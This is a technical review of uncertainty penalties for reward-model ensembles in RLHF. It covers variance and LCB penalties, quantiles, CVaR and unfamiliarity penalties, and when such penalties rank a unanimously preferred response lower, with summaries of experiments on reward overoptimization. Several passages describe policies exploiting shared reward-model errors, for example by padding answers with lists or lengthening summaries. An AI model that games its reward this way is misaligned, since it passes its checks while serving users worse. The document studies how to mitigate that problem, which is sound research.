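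Another of its theorems gives a lower bound on the best attainable improvement, with a penalty of β times the standard deviation of the estimated improvement. The stated confidence is wrong for some values of β. For a single response whose true reward is zero, with β = 0.1, the theorem implies that the bound holds with probability almost 1. It actually holds only if the noise is within 0.1 standard deviations of zero, which happens about 8% of the time.

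Its training method multiplies each response's KL penalty by the variance of that response's reward, rather than subtracting the variance from the reward. This keeps the policy closer to its starting probabilities where the reward models disagree. In one test, the researchers used ten reward models to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, training 80 policies with this method and 80 without it. The policies trained with the method earned less variable rewards from a separate judge model. This is evidence of steadier training, but it does not establish that the variances bound the errors in the rewards.

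### The largest monotone penalty

In the LCB score, V = m − ks, a small rise in rᵢ changes s at the rate (rᵢ − m)/(ns), so

∂V/∂rᵢ = (1/n)(1 − k(rᵢ − m)/s).

The derivative is negative when a member's score is more than 1/k standard deviations above the mean. By Samuelson's inequality, one of n scores can be at most √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean.

To see why, suppose one score is d above the mean. The other n − 1 deviations sum to −d, so their squares sum to at least d²/(n − 1), with equality when those deviations are all equal. The squares of all n deviations sum to ns², so ns² ≥ d² + d²/(n − 1) = d²n/(n − 1), which gives d ≤ s√(n − 1). A reward vector reaches this limit when one member scores a response higher than the rest and the rest agree. B reaches it because its fifth score is 2.4 above the mean, which is exactly two standard deviations.

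The LCB score is monotone everywhere exactly when k ≤ 1/√(n − 1). Within this limit, no member's score can be high enough to make the derivative of the LCB score with respect to it negative. If k is any larger, some reward vectors have a negative derivative and, as with the variance penalty, score lower than a vector they dominate.

| Members | Largest monotone k, divisor n | Largest monotone k, divisor n − 1 |
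|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the standard deviation is computed with divisor n − 1, the score is monotone everywhere only if the standard deviation's coefficient is at most 1/√n. The standard error of the mean is that standard deviation divided by √n, so the score can be at most one standard error below the mean. Confidence bounds usually subtract more than one standard error.

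With two members and k = 1, the LCB score is the lower of the two scores, because the mean is (r₁ + r₂)/2 and the standard deviation is half the gap between them. Eisenstein and colleagues used k = 1, which is above the limit for any ensemble with more than two members.

In the running example, k = 1 gives B a score of 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, below A's 0.9. With k = 0.5, which is the limit for five members, B scores 1.0 and ranks first. A beats B once k exceeds 0.7/1.2, or about 0.58. Between 0.5 and 0.58, B still beats A but would lose to some response that every member scores below B.

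When k is below the limit, the LCB score is one of the maxmin preferences described earlier. It equals the lowest weighted average Σ qᵢrᵢ over weights that sum to 1 and satisfy Σ(qᵢ − 1/n)² ≤ k²/n. These weights form a ball around equal weights, and the ball includes negative weights only when k exceeds the limit, 1/√(n − 1). At k = 1, the weights that give B its lowest average are 0.3 on each of the first four members and −0.2 on the fifth.

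### Units, ensemble size and offsets

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies m, s and V by c, so the ranking does not change. Halving all the scores in the running example removes the failure under the variance penalty. Under the LCB with k = 1, the halved scores give 0.45 for A and 0.2 for B, in the same order as before halving. This makes k easier than λ to carry over from one set of reward models to another. In training, the scale of the rewards still matters because the KL penalty does not scale with them.

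It also means that small disagreements are no safer than large ones. The variance penalty cannot cause a failure if all scores are within 1/(2λ) of the mean. For the LCB score, suppose that n − 1 members give a response the same score and one scores it higher by u. V then differs from the common score by

(u/n)(1 − k√(n − 1)).

This is negative for any k above the limit, however small u is. With five members and k = 1, a response with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1.01 gets 0.998, which is lower than every member's score.

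The failure can also occur when the scores are less lopsided. Suppose five members score a response 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, its penalized reward is 1.586, but a response that every member scores lower, at 0.99, 1.99, 2.99, 3.99 and 4.5, gets 1.609. If the five scores are independent draws from a Gaussian, there is about a 90% chance that the penalized reward at k = 1 has a negative derivative with respect to at least one member's score, whatever the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation.

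Adding members can create failures if the developer keeps k fixed. Five members with k = 0.5 are safe, but ten are not. Suppose nine of ten members give a response 1 and the tenth gives it 4. The mean is 1.3 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so the score with k = 0.5 is 0.85. A response that all ten members score at 0.9 ranks above it, even though every member scores that response lower.

The LCB ranking still depends on the members' zero points. Lowering all of the fifth member's scores by 3 removes the failure under the LCB, as it did under the variance penalty, and at k = 1 gives B a score of 1 and A a score of −0.9. When k is within the limit, offsets cannot create a failure because the score is monotone at every reward vector, but they can still change the order of two responses on which the members disagree.

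### The general condition for spread penalties

The threshold on k is a case of a more general result. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2024) works out when m − g(D) is monotone, where m is the mean, D is a measure of spread, and g is a function that starts at zero and never decreases. D does not change when every score shifts by the same amount, and it doubles when every score doubles. The paper studies financial losses, so the signs are reversed here.

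Let K be the largest possible ratio of D to m − min(r), the distance from the mean down to the lowest score. The score is monotone exactly when K is finite and g never rises faster than 1/K per unit of D.

For the standard deviation of n equally weighted scores, K is √(n − 1). B is again the extreme case, with a standard deviation of 1.2 and a mean 0.6 above its minimum. An LCB score has g(s) = ks, so the condition is k ≤ 1/√(n − 1), as before. Han and colleagues allow outcomes with arbitrarily small probability, which corresponds to an unlimited number of ensemble members, so K is infinite and no positive multiple of the standard deviation gives a monotone score. The variance penalty has g(s) = λs², whose slope grows without limit, so it fails for every λ even in a small ensemble.

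A developer could also use this condition to repair the variance penalty. With five members and λ = 0.5, the penalty's slope reaches the limit of 0.5 at s = 0.5, so the developer could keep the variance penalty up to that point and continue from there along a straight line of slope 0.5. The penalty for B is then 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.475, and B's score is 1.125, the same as under monotone mean–variance preferences.

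Other measures of spread have a finite K at any ensemble size. One that Han and colleagues list is half the mean absolute deviation (the mean absolute deviation is the average distance of the scores from their mean). For B this penalty is 0.48, which leaves a score of 1.12. But one badly wrong member can still raise a response's score without limit, though more slowly than under the plain mean. Each further unit on B's fifth score adds 0.04 to the penalized score, compared with 0.2 for the plain mean.

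### Quantiles and averages of the worst scores

A developer who wants a cautious estimate can also use a low sample quantile, which is the score at a fixed position when the members' scores are put in order, such as the second lowest of five. The minimum is the most cautious quantile. Every sample quantile is monotone, because raising any member's score cannot lower the score at a fixed position.

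These scores can also serve as confidence bounds under two simple models of the members' errors. In the first, each member's score is equally likely to be above or below the true reward, independently of the others. All five are then too high with probability 1/32, so the minimum is a valid lower bound about 97% of the time. In the second, the true reward behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the members' scores, so it is below all five with probability 1/6. The entries for the quantiles hold for any continuous distribution, while those for the LCB scores assume a Gaussian.

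| Rule, five members | Valid if members scatter around the true reward | Valid if the true reward is like a sixth member | Monotone | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCB, k = 0.5 | 81% | 65% | Yes | 1.0 |
| Second lowest | 81% | 67% | Yes | 1.0 |
| LCB, k = 1 | 94% | 77% | No | 0.4 |
| Minimum | 97% | 83% | Yes | 1.0 |

So a developer can get a high level of confidence without accepting monotonicity failures. The minimum is monotone, with the small drawback that it is somewhat more cautious than it needs to be. Under the first model with Gaussian scores, an LCB score needs a k of about 1.28 to match the minimum's 97% confidence, and it then subtracts 1.08 standard deviations from the mean on average, compared with 1.16 for the minimum.

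Both kinds of bound get weaker when they must hold for many responses at once, as the offline guarantee requires. Under the first model, five members need k of about 1.07 for 95% confidence in a single response. For 100 responses, dividing the permitted 5% error equally among them raises k to about 4.3, and B's score falls to about −3.6. Taking the minimum instead can provide this level of confidence with eleven members, but not with five. These figures depend on the members' errors being independent, which is doubtful for models trained on the same comparisons.

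A quantile doesn't depend on how far below it the lower scores are. For example, the second-lowest score is 1 both for B and for a response that one member scores at −10 and the other four at 1. A quantile can also rate a policy that mixes two responses below either response, which violates the uncertainty-aversion axiom. Suppose that only the first member gives one response −10, only the second member gives another response −10, and all the other scores are 1. Each response has a second-lowest score of 1, but a policy that returns each half the time averages −4.5 under two members, so its second-lowest score is −4.5.

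Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Han and colleagues call expected shortfall, fixes this by averaging the lowest fraction α of the scores. It equals the mean when α = 1 and the minimum when α is 1/n or less. With five members and α = 0.4, the response with one score of −10 gets −4.5. CVaR is also a maxmin preference in which no weight can exceed 1/(αn). Raising B's fifth score doesn't change its CVaR at any α up to 0.8.

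### Quantile reward models

Reward models can also predict quantiles directly. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained a single reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, using quantile regression, which penalises overestimates and underestimates at different rates. For the 20% quantile, the loss is 0.8 per unit of overestimate and 0.2 per unit of underestimate, so the best prediction is the value that 20% of the ratings fall below.

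The model predicts quantiles for separate attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, from the features of a frozen language model with 8 billion parameters. A second network weights the attributes based on the prompt. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rate the better of two responses higher, the model scored 91.2. A standard Bradley–Terry model built on the same base model scored 83.6, and ArmoRM, a model of the same size that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8.

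For reinforcement learning, Dorka trains the policy to maximise the average of −exp(−λr) over the predicted reward quantiles r, rather than using one low quantile as the reward. The parameter λ sets the emphasis on low rewards. This average ranks responses in the same order as the multiplier score with τ = 1/λ, so it is monotone. This policy produced fewer extremely negative responses than one trained on a single predicted score.

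However, the distribution represents differences between people's ratings, which more data would not remove. If half of all annotators rate a response 0 and the other half rate it 2, its 20% quantile is 0 no matter how well the model is trained. A low quantile of this kind protects people who would dislike the response, but it does not account for errors in the reward model, which could predict every quantile wrongly for an unfamiliar response.

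### Penalties based on unfamiliarity

Several recent methods base their penalty on the response's features instead of on disagreement, which is closer to the original offline theory. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to keep only the information that predicts human preferences. They found that responses exploiting the reward model's errors were far from the starting policy's responses in the resulting feature space, and they checked this with 4 language models and 15 datasets.

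Miao and colleagues base their penalty on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a distribution relative to the distribution's spread in that direction. They prove that, within their feature space, this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective. The quantity φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ in the linear theory has a similar form, but its Λ comes from the data used to estimate the reward. Their penalty instead measures distance from the starting policy's responses, where the reward model may not be accurate.

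*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the idea to best-of-n sampling with one reward model. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. The penalty is this network's squared prediction error times a weight, since the network should predict poorly on responses unlike those it has seen. The researchers trained the network on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested the method on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks with up to 512 candidates per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and at 512.

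| Selection rule | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced overoptimization on GSM8K. Predicting the reward model's own features was important. When the predictor learned the features of a random network instead, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. Predictors that fitted their training data more closely tended to do worse, apparently because they could also predict unusual responses.

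It is less clear that the score is a lower bound on the true reward. The accompanying theorem assumes linear rewards, responses with Gaussian features, and a learned reward that is exactly right on the features that matter. Without these assumptions, the penalty may be larger or smaller than the reward model's error. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most predictable response worked best, which suggests the penalty helps there mainly by favoring typical answers.

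Penalties of this kind can also rank a response first when every member scores another response higher. If B had unfamiliar features that incurred a penalty of 0.8, its mean of 1.6 would fall to 0.8, below A's 0.9, although every member scores B above A. But raising a member's score for B would always raise B's penalized score, because the penalty depends on B's features, not its scores. The reversal would come from separate evidence that the reward models are unreliable on responses like B. With a penalty on the standard deviation, the only evidence against B is that one member scores it much higher than the others do.

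## Whether agreement among all the models should settle a comparison

When every member scores B above A, a monotone score can't rank A above B. Whether that is the right result depends on what a member's score represents, which could be a candidate for the true reward, one person's view among several, or the reading of an imperfect instrument.

### Members as candidate truths

Suppose that one member's scores are the true rewards, but nobody knows which member it is. Every member scores B above A, so B has the higher true reward. We can choose B without knowing which member is correct or how likely each one is to be correct. In the running example, all five members score A at 0.9, while four score B at 1 and the fifth scores it at 4. B is better by 0.1 if one of the first four is correct and by 3.1 if the fifth is.

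The conclusion also holds under the weaker assumption that B's true lead over A is a weighted average of the members' leads, with no negative weights, because any such average lies between 0.1 and 3.1. But if even the best member can be wrong by up to e on each response, unanimity is conclusive only when that member's lead is greater than 2e. Errors of just over 0.05 in opposite directions on the two responses would reverse a lead of 0.1.

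The conclusion also requires at least one member to rank the replies correctly, and sometimes none does. Eisenstein and colleagues report a wordy reply that failed to answer the user and had a low true reward by their measure, yet every member gave it a positive score. No member was right about that reply, so the argument does not apply to it.

### Members as people with different values

An ensemble could instead represent people who want different things, with one member for each person or group. Unanimous dominance then means that everyone prefers the same option, and the Pareto principle of welfare economics holds that society should rank that option higher too. Choosing A would leave all five people worse off by their own standards, four of them by 0.1 and the fifth by 3.1.

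B benefits the fifth person far more than the others, but choosing A for the sake of equality would not pass any of that benefit on to them. Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake. A developer who wants to favour the worst-off can use the multiplier score, which gives more weight to gains at low scores and still ranks B first. The Pareto principle also requires only each person's own ranking, whereas a variance across people is meaningful only if their scores share a zero point and a unit.

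*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* applies a variance penalty to differences of opinion. In some of its experiments, a language model simulates "a diverse population of human beings" and gives each text a range of scores between 1 and 100, with a wider range when people would disagree more. The method treats the range as a uniform distribution, takes its midpoint as the true reward, and multiplies the KL penalty by the variance.

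Weighting the log-probability penalty by the variance of the models' scores can override a unanimous preference. Suppose the scores range from 58 to 60 for one response and from 60 to 100 for another, and the starting policy produces each half the time. The midpoints are 59 and 80, and the variances are about 0.33 and 133. The policy that maximises the objective as written produces the second, better response only about 22% of the time. When a response becomes less common than it was at the start, its log-probability ratio turns negative, so its penalty becomes a bonus, and the large variance magnifies that bonus.

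The Pareto principle is less compelling when people agree only because they hold different false beliefs. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each is sure he will win. Likewise, five annotators might all prefer B because each believes a different false claim in it. A could then serve all of them better, and their scores would be poor evidence of what they want.

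In most of the ensembles in this literature, the members don't represent different people. Coste and colleagues trained every member on the same labels, which came from a gold reward model rather than from people, and changed only the random seed. Disagreement among their members therefore reflects chance in training, not a conflict of values.

### Members as fallible instruments

If each member's score is a reading of an unobserved reward, all the scores can be wrong in the same direction, just as five thermometers in direct sunlight all read too high. The monotonicity axiom applies to the rewards a developer would actually receive in each state, and the scores are only evidence about those rewards. A developer can therefore obey the axiom and still choose A if B's scores are a sign that B is worse.

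For example, suppose that the ensemble's mean overrates every response by γ times the variance of its scores, so the true reward is m − γs². A's scores have no variance, so A is worth 0.9. B is worth 1.6 − 1.44γ, which is less than 0.9 when γ is above about 0.486. If γ is 0.5, B is worth 0.88, and all five members overrate it, four by 0.12 and the fifth by 3.12. A is then the better response, although B dominates it. The variance-penalised score with λ = 0.5 equals the true reward of every response, so it ranks A and B correctly, which no monotone score can do.

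The result depends on how closely λ matches γ. If γ is only 0.3, B is worth 1.168, and a developer who uses λ = 0.5 wrongly chooses A. A shared bias doesn't by itself make A better, because it cancels if the members overrate A and B equally. A is better only if the ensemble's mean overrates B by at least 0.7 more than it overrates A, and the variance is useful only if it helps predict that difference.

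It is also a strong assumption that the bias keeps growing with the variance. A more cautious model puts a ceiling on it. Suppose that half of all responses are familiar, and the members' scores for them are Gaussian around the true reward with a standard deviation of 0.3. The other half are unfamiliar, and the scores for them have a standard deviation of 1.5 around a value that is 2 too high. With no other information about the true reward, its expected value is

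m − 2 × (probability that the response is unfamiliar).

Five equal scores almost certainly come from a familiar response, so A's expected reward is 0.897. B's scores are so spread out that it is almost certainly unfamiliar, and its expected reward is −0.4. This model also ranks A, the dominated response, first. But it never subtracts more than 2, so B would rank first again if the fifth member's score for B were above about 10.5.

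### Outliers and heavy-tailed errors

A higher score can also lower a Bayesian estimate of the reward when the members' errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than a Gaussian allows. A score far from the others is then more likely to be a mistake, so the estimate moves back towards the value it would have had without that score. If the errors are instead independent and Gaussian with a known spread, raising any score always raises the estimate, whatever the developer believed beforehand.

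In the field statisticians call resolution of conflict, they study what happens to an estimate as outliers move further and further from the rest of the data. Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 produced some of the first results of this kind for models that estimate a single central value, according to *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025).

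The last column of the table applies this to the running example. It assumes independent errors from a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom and a scale of 1, and no prior information about the true reward. The first column of estimates gives the variance-penalised score with λ = 0.5, which is also the true reward if γ = 0.5.

| Fifth member's score for B | Bias of half the variance | Bias of at most 2 | Heavy-tailed errors |
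|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| 2.5 | 1.120 | −0.619 | 1.178 |
| 4 | 0.880 | −0.400 | 1.134 |
| 10 | −3.680 | 0.800 | 1.045 |
| 100 | −763.280 | 18.800 | 1.004 |

With heavy tails, as the fifth member's score rises, the estimate peaks at about 1.178 and then falls back towards 1, the score the other four members give. This causes a monotonicity failure. If the fifth member scores B at 10, B's estimate is 1.045. A response with scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 2.49 gets a higher estimate, about 1.168, even though every member scores it below B.

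However, the effect is bounded and can't justify choosing A in the running example. If errors are independent and symmetric, and larger ones are less likely, the estimate can never fall below the lowest score, although a variance-penalized score can. Let a be the lowest score, and compare two possible true rewards, a + x and a − x. Every member's score is at least as close to a + x as to a − x, so a + x fits the scores at least as well. This holds for every positive x, so the average over all possible rewards is at least a. B's lowest score is 1, so its estimate always exceeds A's 0.9.

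The two explanations also differ on which members are wrong. If errors are heavy-tailed, a very high fifth score means that the fifth member is probably wrong and should count for less. It gives no reason to think that the other four have overrated B, and choosing A is justified only if they have.

A distant outlier still has some effect when the scale of the errors, σ, is unknown. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) shows that with Student's t errors with ν degrees of freedom, each distant outlier leaves a factor of σ^ν in the limiting distribution, which makes large values of σ more probable. An outlier that no longer pulls the estimate towards itself can therefore still make it less certain. A developer who used a low quantile of that distribution would give B a somewhat lower score, but the reduction would not grow indefinitely as the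 outlier became more extreme.

The theory covers models much simpler than neural reward models. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, concluded that the available results did not begin to address the complexity of the models used in routine Bayesian work. Later authors extended the results to linear regression.

### Evidence on whether disagreement tracks error

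A variance penalty can correct a shared bias only if the members' scores spread out more on the responses they overrate together. Eisenstein and colleagues found strong evidence of shared errors, but in the cases they studied most closely the members agreed.

One study looked for large changes in policies during reinforcement learning, then checked whether an ensemble prevented them. The ensemble members had different pretraining seeds, which makes them more diverse than different fine-tuning seeds alone. When an assistant was trained to be helpful, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50% with three of the members used individually and with the whole ensemble. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data contained lists, and they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. On a summarization task, training with the ensemble doubled both the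 length of the summaries and the length of the longest sequence of characters they shared with the source. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles extrapolate. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may make the same mistake. If five members all score a bad response at 3, the variance of its scores is zero, so a variance penalty leaves its score at 3 for any λ.

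Disagreement among the models has some use, since it increased overall as policies moved away from their starting point. How much it can reveal depends on how diverse the models are. When one reward model selected the best of several responses, models with a different pretraining seed scored that response much lower than the selecting model did. Models with the same pretraining seed scored it higher than those with a different seed, which suggests that they shared more of the selecting model's errors. Larger models still showed this gap.

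Gleave and Irving (2022) ran a more direct test in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then used it to label a smaller set of comparisons and trained ensembles on those labels. Each member had a newly initialised final layer and a random selection of the data, but all members started from the same pretrained language model. Because they knew the true preference probabilities, they could measure the error on every comparison and see whether it was larger where the members disagreed.

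The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and reached at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. If the two quantities followed a bivariate Gaussian, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that the more disputed of two comparisons had the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using disagreement to choose the next 4,096 comparisons for people to label did not produce a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing them at random.

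Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. They suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might give adequate estimates, or that developers may need to pretrain several language models separately. Their experiment does not settle the argument about shared bias, because it measured the size of each error but not its direction and did not include responses from a policy optimized against the ensemble.

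The ensemble's average predictions were nonetheless well calibrated. When the ensemble gave a summary an 80% chance of being preferred, people preferred that summary about 80% of the time. The average prediction can be well calibrated even when disagreement among the models is a poor guide to individual errors.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) examined the calibration of a reward model with three scoring heads. They propose that Gleave and Irving's weak correlation might be specific to summarization, because their own data contained more open-ended questions. That is possible, but they tested calibration and did not report a correlation between disagreement and error. They found the minimum score "technically miscalibrated", though it performed better than predicted when it was most certain.

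*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) shows that models can disagree widely on a good answer: its ten identically configured models gave very different scores to a correct account of who created Superman. Arbitrary offsets may explain part of that spread. The paper rules out shared bias by assuming zero-mean errors.

### Modelling the shared bias directly

Supporters of monotone scores can accept that every member may overrate an unfamiliar response. Their reply is that a developer should estimate this bias from evidence of unfamiliarity and subtract it separately:

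combined score = U(r) − b(φ),

where U is a monotone score, φ describes the response's features, and b is the estimated bias. As with the unfamiliarity penalties in the previous section, raising a member's score cannot lower the combined score. Dai and colleagues' finding that reward models are much less accurate on responses unlike their training data supports this approach. Eisenstein and colleagues also call for methods that explicitly represent how far responses have moved from the preference data.

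The main advantage of a bias term is that it can correct errors that all the members share. Suppose every member scores a response at 3, but its features suggest that they overrate it by 2.5. Its combined score is then 0.5, which ranks it below A. However, the developer must learn b from examples where the true reward is known, and an inaccurate b can reject good responses because they are unusual.

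A separate confidence output may not solve this problem. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains one reward model to return both a utility and a confidence score for each response. The model takes examples of the preferences it should follow as input, then predicts a distribution for the probability that one response is better than another. The two responses' confidence scores determine how narrow that distribution is.

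Hong and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, the training loss for a pair of responses is lowest when the distribution's concentration is 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of examples and λ is a penalty weight unrelated to the variance penalty. With λ = 1, this is 3 for one example and 18 for sixteen. The optimum is the same for every pair, so the loss trains the model to be more confident when it has more examples, but not to be less confident about unfamiliar responses. They report better calibration than a generative judge on moral dilemmas, but that test measured whether predictions followed the mixture of preferences in the examples.

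The monotone side's reply does not cover the case where disagreement still predicts shared bias among responses with equally unfamiliar features. In that case, a developer who ignores disagreement is discarding evidence, and the best estimate could fall when one member's score rises, as it does in the model with a bias of at most 2. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether disagreement predicts bias in this way, which is an empirical question.

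### Data that would settle the question

A dataset that could settle the question would contain responses from policies already optimized against an ensemble, along with every member's score for each response, a measure of the response's unfamiliarity, and human quality ratings. To compare two responses to the same prompt, researchers would need to shift the members' scores to a common zero point before calculating variances.

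The researchers could then estimate γ by testing whether the response with the larger variance is worse than its mean score predicts, and by how much. If γ fell to about zero after they accounted for unfamiliarity, the variance would add nothing to a direct model of the bias. If γ remained clearly positive, that would be a reason to use the variance, though not necessarily in a penalty that grows without limit.

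The most informative pairs would be those in which every model prefers one response but its variance-penalised score is lower, though pairs near the threshold would reveal little. In the running example with γ = 0.5, A's penalised score is only 0.02 higher, so under the Bradley–Terry model annotators would choose A about 50.5% of the time. If the fifth member scored B at 10, that prediction would rise to about 99%. Heavy-tailed errors would predict about 46%, and a bias of at most 2 would predict about 52%. If one of the members is correct, B leads by at least 0.1, so annotators would choose A at most 47.5% of the time. With judgements on 400 such pairs, the standard error would be at most 2.5 percentage points, small enough to test the unbounded penalty decisively but too large to separate the other three explanations.

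People should provide these judgements where possible. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as an evaluator, but trained it on the same preference data as the ensemble. A separate language model not trained on those data detected more cases in which further optimization made responses worse.

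## Whether the failure occurs in practice and what experiments show

A monotonicity failure matters in practice only if real candidates include pairs like A and B and choosing A gives the user a worse response. Most experiments with ensemble penalties report the quality of final responses, so they provide only indirect evidence on both points.

### The experiment of Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion, which other researchers had trained on human preferences. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model marked the better one. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. They then trained ensembles of five reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Individual members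 were 60 to 75% accurate.

The best-of-n experiments used 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, all scored with both the ensemble and the gold model. The PPO experiments ran for 3,000 training steps. The baseline in both cases was the average result of optimizing against each of the five ensemble members alone.

With 44-million-parameter members, best-of-n sampling against an ensemble raised the final gold score over the single-model baseline by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. The mean, the minimum and the variance-penalised score with λ = 0.5 all produced gains of this size, which suggests that much of the improvement came from using five models instead of one. With noisy labels, overoptimization eventually lowered the gold score when sampling used the mean, but not when it used the minimum or the variance-penalised score.

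Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

Coste and colleagues also calculated how often each ensemble's response had a higher gold score than a single model's response to the same prompt. In best-of-n sampling with noisy labels and 44-million-parameter members, the mean scored higher 57.8% of the time, the minimum 58.3% and the variance-penalised score 58.2%. In PPO with 7-million-parameter members, the figures were 50.8%, 57.9% and 59.0%. The minimum and the variance penalty differed by 0.1 points in best-of-n sampling, where the standard deviation across the five single models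 was about 1 point, and by 1.1 points in PPO, where it was about 3.7 points.

The minimum and the variance-penalised score did about equally well, although only the minimum is monotone. Monotonicity failures may have been rare, or may seldom have lowered quality. They may also have lowered quality about as much as the minimum did by ignoring four of the five scores. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of monotonicity, because the two rules differ on nearly every response, including those inside the domain of monotonicity.

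The results for different penalty weights λ are slightly more informative. Most reasonable values worked well. A larger λ puts more responses outside the domain, so if failures were common and harmful, the gold score should fall as λ rises. It did not clearly fall, which is mild evidence against common and harmful failures, but a larger λ also protects more against errors, which could hide the harm.

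### How much variance a failure requires

A response can lose to one that it unanimously dominates only if some member scores it more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. With five members, no score can be more than two standard deviations above the mean. A failure is therefore impossible when 2s ≤ 1/(2λ), which gives

s² ≤ 1/(16λ²).

For n members, the largest safe variance is 1/(4λ²(n − 1)). With five members, this is 0.25 for λ = 0.5 and 6.25 for λ = 0.1.

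With five members, the mean is at least half a standard deviation above the lowest score, so the penalised score can fall below every member's score only above a certain variance. The highest score is also at least half a standard deviation above the mean, so there is a second variance threshold above which every response is outside the domain.

| Variance of five members' scores | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
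|---|---|---|
| No failure is possible up to | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| The penalised score can fall below every member's score above | 1 | 25 |
| Every response is outside the domain above | 4 | 100 |

Between the first and last thresholds, the result depends on how the scores are arranged. For example, B and its mirror image, (1, 1, 1, 1, −2), have the same variance, but at λ = 0.5 only B is outside the domain.

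Coste and colleagues plotted the average variance of a 44-million-parameter ensemble during PPO. Without label noise, the variance began low and increased almost threefold when they optimized the mean. With noise, it began much higher and increased by about 2.5 times when they optimized the mean, but by only about 20% when they applied the variance penalty with λ = 0.1.

The average variance would have to start at about 5.2, a standard deviation of about 2.3, for a 20% increase to take it past 6.25. A score difference of 2.3 corresponds to a 91% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. Reward models with an accuracy of 60 to 75% are unlikely to differ that much on a typical response unless their zero points are far apart, so the average variance was probably in the safe range at λ = 0.1. The best-of-n experiment used λ = 0.5, where any standard deviation above 0.5 is outside that range.

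A low average variance does not rule out failures, because each failure depends on the scores of particular responses. If 99% of responses have a variance of 0.1 and the other 1% have the same scores as B, the average variance is about 0.11, well below 0.25. But a set of 12,500 candidates would still contain about 125 responses that could lose to a response they dominate.

The average during PPO also covers only responses the policy still produces, so it leaves out many of those that matter most. In a failure, the dominating response has the higher variance, and training makes the policy less likely to produce it. The average could therefore be low because failures had already changed the policy. We would expect a small rise in variance whether the penalty had steered the policy away from bad responses or good ones.

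Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models whose scores for accepted chat responses had an average variance of 4.22, on a scale of 1 to 20. For ten members, the largest safe variance is 2.78 at λ = 0.1 and 0.11 at λ = 0.5. If the scores for every chat response were Gaussian with a variance of 4.22, roughly 5 to 7% of responses would be outside the domain at λ = 0.1, and almost all of them at λ = 0.5. These percentages include the effect of the models' arbitrary offsets. They are not failure rates, because a failure also requires a dominated candidate with a higher penalised score.

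### Comparing penalties

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, compared a penalty on the reward's standard deviation with one on its variance. They fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter reward model on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They then applied a Laplace approximation, which gives the fine-tuned weights a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values, so each response's reward also has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance.

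They tested several penalty weights in best-of-n sampling, again with 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Accounting for uncertainty considerably improved the gold score. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better with fewer candidates.

This experiment cannot show whether monotonicity failures matter, because the approximation makes the rewards of any two responses jointly Gaussian. Neither penalty can then rank a response below another whose reward is certain to be lower.

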